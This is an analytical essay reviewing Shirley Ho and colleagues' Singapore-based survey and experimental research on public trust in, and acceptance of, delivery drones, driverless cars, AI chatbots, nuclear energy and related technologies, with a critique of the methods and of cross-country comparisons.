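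The news may also influence people by giving them an idea of what everyone else is doing, even if it teaches them nothing about a technology. According to the abstract in NTU Singapore's *New pub on GenAI tech adoption in CiHB (with Yang et al.)*, Xiaodong Yang, Liang Chen, Ho and others studied this for generative AI by surveying 1,061 people and testing a model called the influence of presumed media influence. People who paid more attention to media content about generative AI formed different assumptions about how others use it. These assumptions predicted their own intention to adopt it, through their sense of what is normal, their attitudes and their fear of missing out. Among people who were very optimistic about technology, optimism mattered more than the fear of missing out.

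If the same thing happens with drones, it would explain how attention can predict support when knowledge doesn't. A reader might forget every fact in an article about drone deliveries and still think they are becoming common. However, this was also a survey, and people who plan to use a chatbot may assume that others do too.

### Experiments with messages

The best evidence that media messages can change attitudes to an AI application comes from an online experiment on driverless vehicles that Ho's team published in 2021. Participants read blog posts that presented the vehicles in a good or a bad light, focusing on safety, jobs and the economy, or the data that the vehicles collect. The team took these three themes from an analysis of reports between 2015 and 2020 in *The Straits Times*, Singapore's main English-language newspaper (Tech Xplore, 2021). Participants then rated driverless cars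 on scales such as bad to good. Because the researchers chose what people read, they can attribute differences in attitude between the groups to the posts, which is not possible when people choose their own news.

Safety had the strongest effect on attitudes to driverless vehicles, according to NTU Singapore's *Safety concerns determine level of public support for driverless vehicles* (2021). People who read about the vehicles' dangers were less favourable to them even when they also read a positive post about well-paid new jobs, or about a car that makes life easier by remembering its owner's schedule. Posts that agreed with each other produced stronger attitudes, while posts that contradicted each other left people closer to neutral, although good news about the economy did not fully make up for bad news about safety.

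This fits the finding that support depends on trust in an AI's performance. It fits less well with the delivery-drone survey, in which perceived risks hardly mattered. That may be simply because delivery drones carry parcels rather than passengers. Cheung and Ho also suspect that people were not thinking about the risks of delivery drones, because few are in service in Singapore. The experiment presented people with the dangers of driverless cars just before asking their opinion. A widely reported drone accident might also make people think about the risks, and surveys taken when there was no such news would then be a poor guide to how they react.

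Ho writes that the effects also do not last and that new information easily upsets them. She advises communicators to keep supplying small pieces of new information rather than worry about being first with a message. The advice is sensible if attitudes follow whatever people read last, but it would work equally well for opponents and makers of driverless cars. It also implies that a single article has little effect. If news coverage accounts for the survey results at all, it probably does so through repetition over months or years.

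The source of a message can also affect how people respond to it, even when the source is a machine. Mengxue Ou, Ho and Stanley Wijaya ran an experiment in which a chatbot corrected misinformation about cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells. They varied whether the chatbot had signs of high or low expertise, and whether its correction gave one side or both. The abstract in NTU Singapore's *New pub on AI & misinformation in Science Comm* reports that people found two-sided corrections more credible from the chatbot with signs of high expertise. Credibility in turn helped to explain their attitudes to the meat and their willingness to eat it. People seem to judge AI as a source by the sort of shortcut they use for human experts. But signs of expertise are easy to add, and they would presumably lend the same credibility to a chatbot that was wrong.

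Ho's practical advice raises a similar problem. Cheung and Ho found that people discount what business leaders say about drones. They cite research suggesting that a company can lose less credibility if its audience learns only later who sent the message, and they believe this could help people receive the information more objectively. But Goh and Ho's focus groups said they expected transparency, among other qualities, from AI developers, and people who discovered that a company had withheld its name might trust it less than before. Cheung and Ho themselves warn that persuasion people see as manipulative will undermine confidence in its source. They also argue that it may be ethically wrong to win acceptance for a technology without helping people understand it.

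## How far findings from Singapore surveys can be generalised

Nearly all of Ho's own evidence on AI comes from Singapore, a small, rich city-state whose residents put a lot of trust in their government. Her early work on values used American surveys, and she has since co-written two direct comparisons of Singapore and the United States, though neither is about AI.

### Singapore and the United States

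In *Value predispositions as perceptual filters*, Liang, Ho and colleagues (2015) asked 585 Americans and 719 Singaporeans the same questions about nanotechnology. The Singaporeans knew more about it, saw greater benefits and smaller risks, and supported government funding much more strongly, averaging 6.29 on a scale from 1 to 10, against 4.46 for the Americans. Some of that gap may come from the survey method, because the Americans answered online and the Singaporeans by telephone, and people often give more agreeable answers to an interviewer than online.

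Americans and Singaporeans were about equally religious, but religious Americans were less supportive of funding nanotechnology, while religiosity and support were unrelated in Singapore. Religiosity still affected how Singaporeans' perceptions of risk related to their support. Highly religious Singaporeans who saw little risk were the most supportive of all, and support fell as they saw more risk. Among less religious Singaporeans, perceived risk made no significant difference. In the United States, perceived benefits increased support less among religious people.

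Liang and colleagues suggest that this depends on what each religion teaches. About half of the Singaporean respondents were Buddhist, Taoist, Muslim or Hindu, and the paper describes these faiths as stressing care for nature. The risk questions were mostly about pollution. American Christians, according to this explanation, worry more about scientists playing God. The paper doesn't compare Buddhists with Christians inside Singapore, which would be the obvious test. The filters are also weak, with interaction coefficients of −.11 in Singapore and −.06 in the United States.

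Deference to scientific authority predicted support in both countries. In Singapore it also changed the effect of having heard of nanotechnology. People low in deference were more supportive if they had heard more about it, while highly deferential people were supportive either way. Among Americans, familiarity predicted support whatever their deference. (The paper's abstract has this the wrong way round.)

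The cognitive miser model fits the United States better than Singapore in these data, although one might expect it to fit Singapore especially well. Tested knowledge predicted support in Singapore but not in the United States, even though the quiz was less reliable in Singapore (.57 against .75). All the predictors together explained 45.3 percent of the variance among Americans but only 29.7 percent among Singaporeans. Liang and colleagues conclude that Americans seem to rely more on cues such as deference. This difference may be partly an artefact of measurement, because the two questions about deference correlated at .47 in the United States but only .30 in Singapore, which implies reliabilities of about .64 and .46. Deference would therefore look less important in Singapore even if it mattered equally in both countries.

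A later comparison did not reproduce the difference. In *Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering*, Rosenthal, Irvine and colleagues, including Ho (2023), asked 503 adults in Singapore and 505 in the United States about releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. The team expected deference to predict support more strongly among Americans, as it had for nanotechnology, but found no significant difference. Overall support was also nearly the same in the two countries.

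The only predictor of support that differed between the countries was confidence in the government's ability to deal with climate change, which was more closely related to support for research funding in Singapore (p = .034). The team had predicted this difference, but they compared more than a dozen coefficients, and one result of that strength could easily occur by chance.

### Europe and Asia

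For a wider comparison, Ho's meta-analysis of nuclear energy studies gives the average correlation between trust and each of three attitudes by region, with the number of studies in brackets.

| Trust correlated with | East Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits | .24 (2) | .67 (3) | no figure |
| Perceived risk | −.18 (3) | −.47 (3) | −.21 (2) |
| Acceptance | .20 (3) | .10 (3) | .10 (3) |

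Trust seems to matter more for acceptance in East Asia than in Europe, and more for perceived benefits and risks in Europe. Ho and colleagues report all three regional differences as statistically significant, but under the usual chi-squared test, their test statistics give p-values of about .08 for benefits and .06 for acceptance. Only the difference for perceived risk is clearly significant.

Some of the apparent effect of region may also be due to when the studies were done. Trust was more strongly correlated with acceptance in studies done after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 (.18, against .09 before it), and most of the Asian papers in the analysis appeared in 2013 or later. None of the Asian samples came from Singapore, so the figures can't show whether Singapore is typical of the region.

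Ho's team surveyed 1,000 people door to door in each of five Southeast Asian countries, including Singapore, and found large differences between them. According to NTU's *Public support for nuclear energy in Southeast Asia generally low*, more than half of the respondents in every country opposed developing nuclear energy. In Singapore 22 percent were in favour, while support in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam ranged from 3 to 39 percent. The abstract in NTU's *New article in ERSS (with Agnes Chuah)* (2021) suggests that Fukushima may still have been affecting opinion.

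People can also reach the same judgement for different reasons. In the focus groups described in *Exploring public perceptions of benefits and risks, trust, and acceptance* (2019), Thai and Vietnamese participants said their countries were not ready for nuclear energy. The Thai participants wanted their government to educate the public more, while the Vietnamese participants thought their country lacked the expertise to manage nuclear plants.

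Other patterns do recur across borders. In *Media attention and institutional trust*, Ho, Jia and He (2025) analysed answers from 4,501 people in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. In all three countries, people who paid more attention to the media had more trust in scientists, business operators, governments and environmental organisations. If the news creates this trust, it would be odd for it to raise trust in both the nuclear industry and environmental groups. Perhaps people who follow the news are more trusting in general.

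People who trusted these institutions more also saw greater benefits. But people who trusted scientists more saw greater risks in nuclear energy. They may have believed what scientists told them about the dangers. If so, raising trust in experts would not always make people more comfortable with a technology.

### Culture, government or the press

Differences between Asian and Western results are hard to attribute to a single Asian culture. In their meta-analysis, Ho and colleagues mention the contrast between collectivist and individualist societies and differences in trust in the authorities as possible explanations, but they measured neither. Support for nuclear energy ranges from 3 to 39 percent within Southeast Asia, which a shared culture could hardly explain. The earlier surveys that Rosenthal and colleagues review do not fit this explanation well either. In one, support for solar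 geoengineering was highest in China, while in another it was weaker in Japan and South Korea than in Australia. Culture could still matter at the level of a country or a religion.

Cheung and Ho note that Singaporeans consistently rate their government as highly trustworthy, and warn that their drone results may not carry over to places without that trust or without regulated news media. They would not expect trust in the authorities to predict support as well where people do not see those authorities as trustworthy stewards of AI.

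This seems to confuse how much people trust their government with how closely that trust is related to support. Singaporeans trust their government, yet few of them want nuclear energy. In a country where only half the population trusts the authorities, trust could predict support very well. The strong correlation between trust and perceived risk in Europe might be an example, though the meta-analysis does not report how much Europeans varied in their trust of the authorities.

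The argument about the press is more convincing. Coverage of delivery drones in Singapore was sparse and mostly neutral or positive, which Cheung and Ho call typical of the country's media. Singapore also regulates speech more than the United States does. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a 2019 law that lets ministers issue takedown notices for online statements they judge false. If nearly all the coverage is favourable, people who follow it closely will mostly see reasons to approve of drones. In a country where newspapers campaign against drones, attention to the news could instead predict opposition.

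Politics may make an even bigger difference. In Ho's American stem cell study, knowledge affected support less among conservatives. Ideology is likely to have less of this effect in Singapore, where political views vary less. In the geoengineering survey, Singaporeans and Americans had almost the same average position on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, but the Americans' answers were more spread out (a standard deviation of 1.71 against 1.10). An article that reassures most Singaporean readers might reassure some Americans and irritate others, and the American average would hide both reactions.

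These studies do not separate the effects of culture, institutions and the press, because Singapore differs from the United States in all three. A better comparison would be with somewhere more similar, such as Taiwan, which also has an ethnic Chinese majority but a much freer press. If attention to the news predicted support for drones in Singapore but not in Taiwan, the press would be a more likely explanation than culture.

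### What one-off surveys leave open

The more basic problem is that most of these surveys questioned people only once, so their correlations don't show which factor influences which. In the delivery-drone survey, for example, the credibility of the authorities correlates with perceived benefits at .57 and with support at .60, and perceived benefits correlate with support at .59.

The survey can't show whether people support drones because they see benefits or see benefits because they support drones. If credibility affected support only by making people see more benefits, credibility and support would correlate at .57 × .59, or about .34. The actual correlation is .60, so this model also needs a direct link between them. If credibility instead led people to support drones, and supporters then convinced themselves of the benefits, credibility and benefits would correlate at .60 × .59, or about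 .35. The actual correlation is .57, so this model needs a direct link too. With those links added, both models fit the three correlations perfectly.

Cheung and Ho accept this and say that they make no causal claims. Rosenthal and colleagues say the same of their data, but add that a mediation model needs a causal order and that theirs was logical. That is a fair defence of testing the model, but a good fit is not evidence that the order is correct.

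The surveys also rely on self-reports, and Cheung and Ho mention that people may misremember, for instance, how much attention they pay to the news. Some people also tend to give high ratings whatever the question, which might help explain why respondents who saw more benefits in drones also saw more risks, although earlier research usually finds the opposite. Cheung and Ho interpret this pattern as ambivalence, which is also possible.

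If the habit is common, it biases the comparison between the two models. It would raise the correlations among trust, perceived benefits and support, since respondents rated all of them on similar five-point scales. It would affect scores on the knowledge quiz much less, because half of the ten statements were false. Shortcuts would then look stronger than knowledge partly because Cheung and Ho measured them in the same way as support.

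The 2023 drone survey was also conducted online and in English, and Cheung and Ho acknowledge that it missed older people who are not comfortable with technology. The 2011 nanotechnology survey, by contrast, offered interviews in English, Mandarin and Malay. Quotas for the 2023 survey matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity but not for education, and 54 percent of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, probably a higher share than among Singaporean adults as a whole. Anything unusual about the 2023 sample could affect all four papers that use it.

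Most respondents were also judging something they had never used and had perhaps only just read about. In the geoengineering study, everyone first read a short description of the technology's benefits and the concerns about it, which Rosenthal and colleagues admit made the survey less like real life. Respondents barely distinguished between funding the technology and deploying it, although paying for research is a much smaller step than altering the atmosphere. The upper estimate of the correlation between the two kinds of support was .96. These answers may be first impressions that would change after a month of news coverage.

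A panel study would help with the order of events. Researchers could estimate

support in year 2 = a + b × support in year 1 + c × trust in year 1

and then swap support and trust. If earlier trust predicts later support (c is above zero), but earlier support does not predict later trust, trust probably comes first. Researchers would need several more rounds of interviews to separate the influence of lasting traits from that of changes in trust.

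Experiments test causes more directly. Ho's team has already varied the content of messages about driverless cars. A natural next step would be to give people the same report on drone safety and vary only whether it is attributed to the government, a university or a company. Running this experiment in Singapore and in a country where few people trust the government would also test Cheung and Ho's expectation about trust.

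### Chatbots and regulation

Results for drones may not apply to the AI that people now use every day. Cheung and Ho draw on a framework that distinguishes a general tendency to trust automation from *learned* trust, which comes from experience with a system. Few Singaporeans have had a parcel delivered by an autonomous drone, so respondents' answers must depend largely on general tendencies and on what others say. Chatbot users can judge the answers for themselves, at least on subjects they know, so the credibility of scientists and officials probably matters less to them.

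Evidence from Singapore is consistent with experience with AI shaping attitudes to it, but can't establish that it does. Trajano, Seet and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,014 adult residents online in May 2024 for *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore*, a report from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies. Of these residents, 601 had used ChatGPT. People who used AI more often were more inclined to trust it to operate ethically. The report suggests that exposure may reduce scepticism, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it.

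The report also offers a version of the knowledge-deficit model, attributing people's fear of AI largely to a lack of knowledge. This fits poorly with its finding that the best-educated respondents were the most likely to recognise that AI could cause harm. They were also more likely to see AI's benefits, so education may lead people to expect both greater harms and greater benefits. The survey asked people how familiar they felt with AI but did not test what they knew.

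The people who most support drones in Ho's surveys do not necessarily want fewer rules. Cayabyab and Trajano (2026), in *Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in Singapore*, analysed the same May 2024 survey and found that people who described themselves as more attentive to ethical questions were more supportive of AI research, AI use and, most strongly, AI regulation. Older people used AI less but favoured regulation more. People who describe themselves as highly ethical may also be keen to give responsible-sounding answers, so the link with regulation could be weaker than it looks.

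Trust may well work differently for AI policy too. People who trust both the government and the companies are more likely to support delivery drones. But someone who trusts the government and distrusts the companies has more reason to want strict rules than someone with the opposite views, or with equal trust in both. The harms people fear from AI also differ from those of a drone crash. Asked to list them, Trajano and colleagues' respondents most often named scams and other cybersecurity threats, followed by social effects such as job losses, misinformation and overreliance. A person could be enthusiastic about chatbots and still worry about all of these. Ho's results are therefore a poor basis for predicting what the public wants from AI policy.

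### Acceptance as a goal

Much of this research examines what explains public acceptance, and its practical advice is often about how to increase it. The Breakthrough Institute's *Shirley Ho* profile describes her state-funded project on nuclear attitudes in Southeast Asia as intended to influence nuclear policy and research. In the meta-analysis, Ho and colleagues suggest that messages meant to raise acceptance should emphasise the benefits of nuclear energy, and that campaigns could reach women through Instagram and Pinterest. Liang and colleagues warn that religious beliefs may hold back American nanotechnology unless officials reassure religious groups about its regulation.

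Howell (2019), in *Science & the Authoritarian*, gives reasons to think that a deferential public is not an advantage, even when the aim is acceptance. In this doctoral dissertation, which Scheufele supervised, Howell used American surveys to study what deference to scientific authority involves. More deferential people were more likely to hold anti-democratic views about who should decide on the social effects of science, including moral questions that science can't answer. Howell distinguishes deference from trusting scientists or respecting their knowledge. The usual survey questions about deference also have problems of validity and reliability, so someone with a high score would not necessarily exclude citizens from these decisions.

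The same difficulty affects how researchers interpret public deliberation. In the meta-analysis, people who had taken part in deliberation on nuclear energy saw nuclear energy as riskier (r = .23, from only two studies). Ho and colleagues respond by discussing what can make deliberation ineffective, such as lack of time or existing distrust. But the participants may have learned about real risks, in which case the deliberation was effective.

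Ho and her co-authors want more than the public's agreement. In the meta-analysis, they advise governments not to use consultations to rubber-stamp decisions they have already made, and to revise their laws in response to what people tell them. Ho has also told policymakers plainly that the public in all five Southeast Asian countries is against having a nuclear plant. Cheung and Ho are uneasy about acceptance without understanding, and write that people would ideally support AI because they understand it. Yet they recommend teaching the public about the technology as a way of "securing support". Some people who come to understand delivery drones may have good reasons to oppose them.
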